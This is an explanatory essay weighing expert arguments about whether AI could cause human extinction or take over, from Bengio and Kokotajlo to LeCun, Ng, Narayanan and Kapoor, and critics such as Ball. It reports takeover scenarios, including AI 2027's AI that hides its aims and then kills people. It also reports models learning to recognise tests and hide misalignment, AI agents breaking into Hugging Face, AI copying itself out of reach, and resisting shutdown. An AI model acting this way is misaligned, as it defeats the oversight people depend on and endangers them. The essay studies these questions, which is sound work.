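Outsiders can check much of this, since anyone could use ChatGPT and researchers have since measured the trend. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio cited work by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR measured tasks by how long they take a person, and found that the length of task the best systems could complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued for five years, the length would grow about 380-fold, so a system that could do an hour's work would be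 able to do more than two months' work. Bengio thought the trend pointed to human level in about five years, but acknowledged that the tasks were of a particular kind and that nobody can know the future.

His estimate also drew on evidence from his own research, which was harder to check. For more than two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks, and he thought it might close the gap in reasoning.

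ChatGPT and its successors also alarmed people outside the field's leadership. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said of the technology in 2023, "I think it's terrifying", according to Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*. His remark is strong evidence of how he felt, but it adds no new evidence about the danger.

More recently, Dwarkesh Patel, a commentator who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, changed his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of its progress in mathematics. That progress is unusually easy to verify because people and computers can check a proof. For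 the same reason, mathematics may be a poor guide to other fields. Hinton has pointed out that an AI can set itself mathematical problems, test its answers and learn from its failures, which is much harder to do in politics or medicine. Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence will arrive, which is a separate question from whether people will be able to control it.

### Why researchers had looked away

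Bengio thinks he needed more than new evidence. He wrote that he had understood Russell's argument in 2019 but had been "looking the other way". AI researchers want to believe that their work does good, and it is painful to think that it might destroy what they care about. He wrote that "human nature will lead us towards brushing aside these thoughts" or towards reassuring arguments. Thinking about his children and his small grandson broke this habit, and he says love, not fear, made him change direction.

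This may explain why some researchers reject the warning, but it can't show that they are wrong, because people can have a self-serving reason to believe something true. Love for a grandchild isn't evidence about AI either, and might make a person overestimate a threat. Bengio wrote that people on both sides, himself included, may be biased, and he objected equally to certainty of doom and to ridiculing the idea as science fiction. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he said he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

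David Krueger, a professor of machine learning in Montreal who once studied under Bengio, came across deep learning in 2012 through Hinton's online lectures and realised that it might lead to superintelligence within a few decades. He already knew the arguments about extinction, but assumed that the experts had good reasons not to worry. He joined the field to find out what those reasons were, and later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he found "nobody was really thinking about it".

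Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, blames the field's history for researchers' dismissal of the risk. After several waves of excitement came to nothing, most researchers had by 2012 narrowed their ambitions to particular tasks, such as driving a car, and no longer asked what would happen if they succeeded in reproducing human intelligence. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers tended to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. Krueger told the committee that for most of his career the subject was taboo, and that researchers feared losing their jobs if they raised it.

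If he is right, the silence of most AI researchers before 2023 is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, since few of them had looked into it. But his account comes from his own experience, and he was already worried when he entered the field. He also told the committee that he had initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, which helped to break the silence.

Krueger does not expect the danger to deter everyone who understands it. He imagines a system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone, and thinks many people might switch it on.

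### Bengio's more hopeful view

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. He said in Goldman (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he was now "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. His confidence came from his research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025.

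He calls the design Scientist AI. In his 2025 talk, he compared today's training to training an actor, who learns to imitate people and then to please them. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain what people do. For example, when a job applicant says "I agree with you", a language model learns that people say such things in interviews and can say them too. A Scientist AI would record only that the applicant said so, then weigh possible explanations, including that the applicant just wanted the job.

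A Scientist AI would predict and explain but would have no goals of its own. If the design worked, the system would have no reason to resist shutdown. Developers could also use it to guard an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate whether the action was likely to cause harm and, if so, block it.

Bengio still thinks the danger is real, but he also thinks it has a technical solution, and he admits that few others who work on catastrophic risks share his confidence. Outsiders can't judge the idea properly until someone builds a capable system this way and tests it. Companies would also have to use it, and Bengio says commercial pressure is pushing them towards agents instead. A month before the interview, he wrote in Time's *We're Not Ready for AI's Risks* that the question was whether solutions would arrive in time.

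### What people in the laboratories have said

Some leaders of AI companies were worried before those companies had built much. In 2011 Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a system was more likely to be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal than to be the evil machine of science fiction.

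No laboratory had anything close to superintelligence in 2011 or 2015, so neither man was reporting a secret. Altman's reason was the familiar argument from instrumental convergence, which readers can assess as well as he could.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies more on what his company has observed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries that training is unpredictable and that a model could pick up dangerous tendencies from it. The model might even learn rebellion from the science fiction in its training data. He rejects the idea that powerful AI will almost inevitably seek power because power is useful. Anthropic publishes many of its experiments, so outsiders can read and criticise them, but only the company can examine its models fully.

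These leaders are building the technology that worries them. Bengio, who has talked to many of them, said in January that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He suspects them of "motivated cognition", the same reluctance to think certain thoughts that he had seen in himself.

Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons depend most on inside knowledge. His job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit.

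His main fear is that the companies will hand AI research over to AI. He said models already write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he saw about a 50% chance that the whole research process will be automated by the end of 2028. People would then be like a board of directors overseeing a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs' explanations of what was going on. He also expects misalignment to become harder to detect, because models are getting better at recognizing tests and hiding evidence.

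Kokotajlo quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Selsam also predicted that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If he is right, inside knowledge will become less reliable too, since even the researchers will depend on the models' accounts to understand their own systems.

Outsiders can test some of this when the forecast's date arrives, but they need access to test much of the rest. Kokotajlo told the senators that rogue groups of AI agents had been involved in several incidents, and that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one, the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

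Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the most advanced work. Kokotajlo said that if they meant it, progress towards automating AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic would visibly slow. Outsiders could see this only if the companies regularly published measurements of that progress, and he asked Congress for much more transparency.

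## The view that takeover is implausible

Some experts accept that AI is powerful, or soon will be, but think a takeover is implausible. Yann LeCun, the best known of them, has said that AI could reach human level within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. But in October 2026 he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

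These experts doubt that a powerful system would want control, or that it could gain control before people stopped it. Other sceptics based their arguments on things AI could not do, and those arguments have fared worse.

### Limits that AI has passed

Soon after the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, the computer scientist Alan Bundy argued that AI systems were excellent in very narrow areas and useless elsewhere. AlphaGo could not drive a car, or even move the pieces on a board. Bundy thought the threat came from machines that were "too dumb", and that such machines could kill individuals but not humanity. Another AI researcher, Scott Fahlman, thought no takeover was possible for at least a couple of decades, because deep learning had brought progress in recognising patterns but not in planning. The blogger alfredmacdonald reproduces both arguments in *Do AI experts think of AI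 as an existential threat to humanity?*

The psychologist Steven Pinker made similar predictions, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reminded him of them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). In 2022, Alexander expected larger language models to stop failing at sums such as adding one trophy to two, while Pinker guessed that they would still fail. A year later, Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

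In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven math problems that carry a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude and guided the approach until Claude got ahead of Alpöge near the end. The community behind Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof. By early December, according to djbinder's *Quantifying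 the mathocalypse*, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

The argument that AI is safe because it cannot reason through a long problem no longer holds. LeCun's criticism of language models is also out of date. He objected that they spend the same amount of computation on every response and cannot think at length about hard problems. Each step may still take a fixed amount of computation, but a system that can take enough steps to settle the Navier–Stokes problem has overcome this limit in practice.

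Pinker has a more careful argument that the proofs do not refute. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, so mathematics is a poor test of how fast an AI could learn to build a virus, run a chip factory or manage a rebellious population.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, which counts against Bundy's view of AIs as narrow experts. These points answer the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing when applied to machines. An AI would still need experiments, as people do, but it could gain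 an advantage by learning more from the same results.

### Whether a machine would want to dominate

LeCun's main argument applies to an AI of any ability. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that makes people want to dominate others. He later added that the debate confuses intelligence with dominance. According to The Decoder, he argued that the smartest people do not automatically end up in charge, and that the boss of a company is often not the smartest person there. Fahlman went further, arguing that AI faces the opposite pressure, because evolution rewarded ambition in our ancestors but developers will try to keep it out of their machines.

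The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that would resist being switched off, even with no survival instinct, because it could no longer play chess. LeCun's own account of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this answer rather well. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, they broke into another company's computers because it helped them with a task, without any urge to dominate.

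LeCun is still right that an AI without evolved drives would not seek power for its own sake. How much power it seeks should depend on its task and its training, and people have some influence over both, which they never had over human instincts. Fahlman's point about pressure is less reassuring, because developers can only train out tendencies they notice, so a system that hides a tendency escapes the pressure.

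LeCun also expects engineers to build safe systems. He wants AI that pursues explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, and compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. Such machines might well be safer than today's agents. But nobody has built one that matches people at most work, and companies are meanwhile selling agents based on the language models he wants to replace. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and regulators can ground a fleet after one. People might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

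LeCun calls incidents like the July attack "totally preventable". He blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed-off computer environments in which companies test their agents. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a general form of this argument, which holds that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings, so people should work on those failings. They reply that a determined defender of this argument can trace any disaster back to somebody's mistake. The claim then becomes true by definition and no longer helps anyone judge whether people will avoid the mistakes. Better sandboxes would help, but LeCun also says that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity, so it is hard to be confident that they will build better ones.

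### The missing route to extinction

Andrew Ng, a former head of the research team Google Brain, had a simpler objection to the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction". He respected Hinton and Bengio, so he promised to ask people who did see how it could happen and to report back. He also pointed to past panics over new technology, when people feared that lifts would cause brain fever and called the car "the devil wagon".

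By August 2026, when he shared a stage in Las Vegas with Hinton and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li, Ng accepted that AI posed cybersecurity risks. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he still rejected the idea of generative AI as a "separate species" that might seize control. He said that people have absorbed decades of context from conversations and experience, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up "for many decades". This is another prediction about what AI cannot do. The mathematical proofs do not contradict it, since a mathematical problem comes with most of the context needed to solve it. But Ng's wider doubt about extinction would be sounder if it did not rely on this prediction.

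Several people have now described how an AI takeover could happen. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, a superintelligent AI hides its aims until people trust it. It brings them cures and prosperity while it covers the prairies with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with slow-acting biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker quotes this passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) as an example of what he doubts. He mocks the forecast for giving 2027 as the most likely year, though the passage he quotes puts the killing in 2030. He had earlier called most such scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026).

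If people who warn of takeover argue in general terms, Ng can ask how it would happen, and if they describe a specific route, each added detail makes that route less likely. They can fairly answer that a beginner who plays a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner knows that the champion is better and is trying to win, and sceptics dispute both claims about AI. Ng's question also matters in practice, because a government that wants to protect people has to decide whether to spend money on screening DNA orders, securing power stations or something else, and it cannot make that choice from the general argument.

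During the discussion in Las Vegas, Hinton described one concrete step toward takeover, using a computer worm that researchers at the University of Toronto had reported. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw everywhere, whereas this one uses a language model to find new flaws as it goes, so "it can keep spreading". A worm like this would help an AI copy itself out of reach, but the AI would still have to work out what to do next.

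On the same occasion, Li asked for "science, not science fiction" in the debate and called AI "a rapidly evolving tool". She was complaining about black-and-white rhetoric in general, which she thinks frightens the public and leads to bad policy. She did not argue in detail against takeover, but the word "tool" implies an argument, since a tool has no goals of its own. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to have goals anyway: systems that pursue goals are worth more money, and training may produce such systems unintentionally. The first reason is already visible in the market for AI agents. The second needs to be tested by experiment, which is presumably how Li would want to settle it.

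### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

A more developed objection starts by granting that superintelligence is possible. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay that Noema magazine published in July 2023, ask what such a system would need before it could kill everyone. They find that each requirement gives people a checkpoint, a moment at which to notice the danger and act:

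1. To survive without people, the AI would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and people could reconsider at every major step.
2. To kill on a large scale, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. People can stop governments from building autonomous weapons of this kind, and should do so even if AI never becomes very intelligent.
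3. To damage the environment enough to threaten people, it would need a vast expansion of computing and energy use, and "data centers do not build themselves".
4. To get people to do any of this on its behalf, it would have to manipulate them. Societies can teach people to recognise manipulation and write software to detect it, as they already do with fraudulent emails.

The AI would depend on people until it passed the first checkpoint, just as people depend on plants for oxygen. Richards and colleagues therefore expect a superintelligence to want humanity preserved. They noted that the AI of 2023 made logical errors, but assumed for the sake of argument that it would overcome them, so the proofs of 2026 don't undermine their reasoning. However, their forecast about robots could still turn out wrong.

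Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, distinguish the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, and think the later ones offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people through fake identities, and break into military networks through undiscovered software flaws. It would also expect people to try to switch it off, so it could store copies of itself elsewhere beforehand. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was more worried about misuse.

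Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence. A system defined as better than people at hacking and persuasion will get past defences against both. But an AI that got rich by trading shares would still need workers to run a copper mine until machines could replace them. The first checkpoint is therefore harder for an AI to get past than the others. It is also the one that companies are most eager to remove, because automation is profitable. *AI 2027* describes an AI that waits until the factories are ready.

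People could also prevent a takeover earlier, by not building the system. Pinker wrote in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising, but it requires developers to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then all refrain from building it. Developers have often been surprised by new abilities in the models they trained, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but false explanations. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months, and none did.

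The oxygen comparison also has a gap. People look after many plants because they need them, but the plants do not decide anything. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to let them govern. Dependence therefore protects people against extinction while it lasts, but gives them much less protection against takeover. Another of the essay's examples may even support the opposing view. Richards and colleagues note that early land plants probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere. They use this to show that intelligence does not determine which species survive, but it also shows that a species can destroy others without competing with them or meaning them any harm.

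Richards and colleagues argue that extinction by AI, though not impossible, is too unlikely to count as a global priority. They compare worrying about it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from being wrong is infinite. The comparison works if the probability is tiny. Someone who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's 10% can be concerned without assuming an infinite loss, so the comparison depends on the disagreement over probability that the checkpoints were supposed to settle.

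### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasized the role of institutions. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They distinguished between inventing AI methods, developing products and the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each has its own speed limit, so they expected the large economic effects to take decades. For example, even after a diagnostic program passes a medical examination, a hospital has to test it, train staff and settle who is responsible for errors before relying on it.

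Narayanan and Kapoor thought people could stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" because they thought the concept confuses capability with power. In their view, humans get their power from using tools, and they can use AI as one. *AI as Normal Technology* lists ways to control an AI besides giving it good goals or having someone watch every step. These include audits, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. For example, a bank could let an agent read accounts without letting it move money.

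These methods could work on a very capable system, so the argument did not rest on AI being poor at mathematics. But someone still has to apply them, and dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, objects that profit and the race between the United States and China may remove the obstacles. In *AI 2027*, both governments set up special economic zones where the usual rules do not apply. Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle to an AI that breaks the rules. The hospital may take years to adopt an AI, but an AI that steals computing power does not have to wait to be adopted. So slow adoption gives people time to adapt to the AI they choose to use, but careful limits on access matter more against an AI that has escaped.

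Kapoor partly agreed with his opponents in November 2025. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) held that nobody had solved alignment, so training alone could not make AI safe. They recommended keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and from improving itself unmonitored. They also predicted that AI would keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

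A year later the position had shifted further. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, and had seen little use in imagining what lay beyond it. The three now want to measure progress towards self-improvement so that there is early warning of it. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects, but they think adapting will take "dramatic institutional change". They see alignment as only one defence among many, and think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover.

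A sceptic about takeover need not deny the danger outright. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that predictions about superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with one about how fast and how far it will go, and someone can reject the second while accepting much of the first. Gary Marcus's objection to Coxon was likewise about a deadline. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but insisted that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks. A reader could agree with him about 2030 and still worry about extinction by 2050.

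### Whether self-improvement would run away

How fast AI advances depends largely on whether I. J. Good's intelligence explosion happens. Good explained why a machine might improve on itself, but not why the gains should stay as large. If each AI designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the hundredth successor is almost 14,000 times as capable as the first AI. But if each gain is only four-fifths as large as the one before, so that 10% is followed by 8% and then 6.4%, the total gain levels off at about 63%, however many generations follow.

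The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that there is little reason to expect AI systems to improve themselves rapidly until they far surpass humans. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping chip density doubling took 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI made half of the work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go less than twice as fast. And when computing power has grown exponentially, performance has often improved only linearly, as the ratings of chess programs did.

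The chip example can also support the opposite conclusion. Density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers. People take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy an AI that does research as often as it can pay for the computing power. Progress would then speed up only if the extra copies outpaced the growing difficulty of the problems, and nobody has measured that for AI research as a whole.

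*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing stops AI progress at human level. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause extinction. It notes that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit, but weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a Go program can play itself millions of times and always learns who won. Most research doesn't give such clear and immediate results.

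Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this difference. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. The same year's mathematical proofs, by contrast, are easy to check. The rejections support Thorstad for now, but they reflect the abilities of 2026 agents, and the group plans to repeat the test as models improve.

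Even if Thorstad is entirely right, part of the takeover argument would still hold. Carlsmith's version does not require superintelligence, and developers could build the systems it does require through years of ordinary progress. Slower progress would mainly improve the odds of catching a problem in time, because people would see more failures while AI was still weak enough to contain, and the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe would be further apart.

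## The view that the extinction story serves the AI industry

The science writer Philip Ball thinks that arguing with the AI companies about the probability of a takeover already concedes too much. In his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the real dispute is about "the framing", meaning who tells the story of extinction and why everyone else defers to them.

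He answers that the industry has set the terms of the debate. It drew on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and added two of its own: that exceptionally clever men build things nobody else can understand, and that technical progress is a law of nature nobody can stop. A politician who accepts both has no basis for contradicting an engineer who predicts the end of the world.

In a September column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball wrote that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had given their warnings in good faith, and he suspects that the companies now believe their own myth. He criticises the interviewers more sharply. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face, which anyone could have read about. Ball thinks the reply should have been "That's all you've got?"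 On the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter said only "Wow. Oh my god" after Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure of more than 10% "not unreasonable".

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Ball, journalists assume that the people who make a technology know best what it will do, so a junior researcher can become an authority on extinction overnight. Politicians may make the same assumption. In May 2026, on Bender's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Nathalie Maréchal said that Bernie Sanders had accepted the warning "hook, line, and sinker", including the idea of a conscious AI that takes over. Bender called this "absolutely dreadful". But the argument that AI could take over does not require it to be conscious, so they were criticising one of the argument's weaker versions.

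Ball explains why journalists deferred to Coxon better than he explains why they noticed him. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers a simpler explanation for the attention in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face attack and the Navier–Stokes proof had dried out by September. He also says that "fear sells". On this account, Coxon could have received the attention without anyone in the industry planning it.

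### Criticism that works as advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a company's boasts at face value and turns them into warnings. For example, a critic who writes that an advertising algorithm can control voters' minds helps the company sell its advertising, even if the critic has no link to the company and hates it.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the word to Coxon and Hubinger and defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This definition requires an intention to promote, which Vinsel's did not, and Jones gives no evidence that either man had it. The charge also holds only if the claims about AI's power are false. In 2023, a correct prediction that AI would soon solve famous mathematical problems would have sounded like an advertisement.

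Ball makes a related point about blame. Newspapers reported that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that outside investigators described the agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters", yet did not describe the company as an investigator with duties of its own. Both are right to draw attention to the company's role, but the company's responsibility does not make the agents less dangerous.

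### The movements behind the idea

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the fear of extinction by AI to a group of overlapping movements they call the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, singularitarians expect runaway technological progress, and longtermists hold that the far future matters enormously. Gebru and Torres connect the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the same ideas inspire people both to build superhuman AI and to fear it.

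The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes this argument in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). Grba notes that Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk included a failure to reach technological maturity. A fair and sustainable society that never advanced much further would therefore count as a catastrophe, alongside nuclear war. Grba also objects to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, which can make almost any speculative danger outrank poverty. If 10 quadrillion people might live in the future, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all equals an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today.

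This is a good objection to anyone who argues from the interests of future generations. Hubinger doesn't need that argument, because a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would alarm someone who cared only about people already alive. Yoshua Bengio says he changed direction because of his children and grandson. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave their warnings decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed.

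An odd background does not make someone wrong either. New Lines Magazine's *AI hype and panic are two sides of the same coin* describes the rationalist community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the best-known people predicting AI doom. One member's thought experiment about a vengeful future AI gave others nightmares, and Yudkowsky wrote 122 chapters of Harry Potter fan fiction. The magazine's writer says none of this is a reason to dismiss him.

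Grouping people into movements can also misclassify them. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen has argued at length that AI will not destroy the world, and President Trump has described such fears as part of a "sick conspiracy".

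Grba thinks science fiction helps to hold these movements together. Writers borrow from science and engineers borrow from fiction, which can make an idea seem established simply because everyone in the field grew up with it. According to Religion News Service, for example, Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, credited the short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which a newborn machine intelligence crashes planes and launches missiles until humanity is extinct. In another episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender said she sensed fiction's influence in the industry's stories about inevitability. Another speaker wondered why technologists who love these books fail to notice that they are the villains.

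Grba is less reliable on what the warning claims. He writes that software built to pursue a set goal has no reason to make domination its "ultimate purpose". This is a fair criticism of Skynet, but Bostrom treats power as a means to some other goal.

### What a company gains and loses

Ball calls alarm "a kind of salesmanship", because warning that a technology could end civilisation implies that it is very powerful. Investors may draw the same conclusion. A company that presents itself as the careful one can also attract worried researchers and safety funding from donors and governments. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the same people are likely to profit from both AI and investment in AI safety.

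Anthropic's share offering in October 2026 looks like an example of the extinction story serving the industry. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company presented the offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, and spent 93 of the filing's 335 pages on risk factors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

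But the law requires companies to tell investors about risks, and investors can sue over an omitted risk, so lawyers tend to list everything. The length of the list therefore proves little. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. The second longest, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

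A company might also want rules that hurt smaller rivals. Grba describes the argument that governments should license only the leading developers, since nobody can be sure that every developer will build safe AI. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $20 million. Sam Altman gave critics some reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate.

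But a company that calls its product dangerous invites rules that bind it as well as its rivals, or a ban like the one Sanders and Casar want. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during September's alarm. Talk of slowing down also carries a legal risk. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust suit that month accused the companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers. The accusation is also a version of the self-interest charge, since companies that slow down together need not fear that one of them will pull ahead.

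On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They allege that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

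Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders against them. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". It also cites Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", a Google DeepMind paper about harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg on the need to keep control of superintelligence. The plaintiffs agree with the companies' claims about the danger, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

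A company whose leaders have called AI a threat to humanity will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the warnings can cost it money. That does not prove the warnings were sincere, because Altman and Musk made some of these remarks more than ten years before anyone sued over them.

### How well the motive fits the speakers

Commercial interest cannot explain where the idea came from, since Turing, Wiener and I. J. Good had no AI company to promote. It is also a poor explanation for the warnings of people who left AI companies, such as Hinton, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic but said publicly that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which was unlikely to help the company's marketing. Altman is a harder case. He had not yet co-founded OpenAI when he gave his 2015 warnings, but his remark about great companies suggests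 he had already seen the commercial opportunity.

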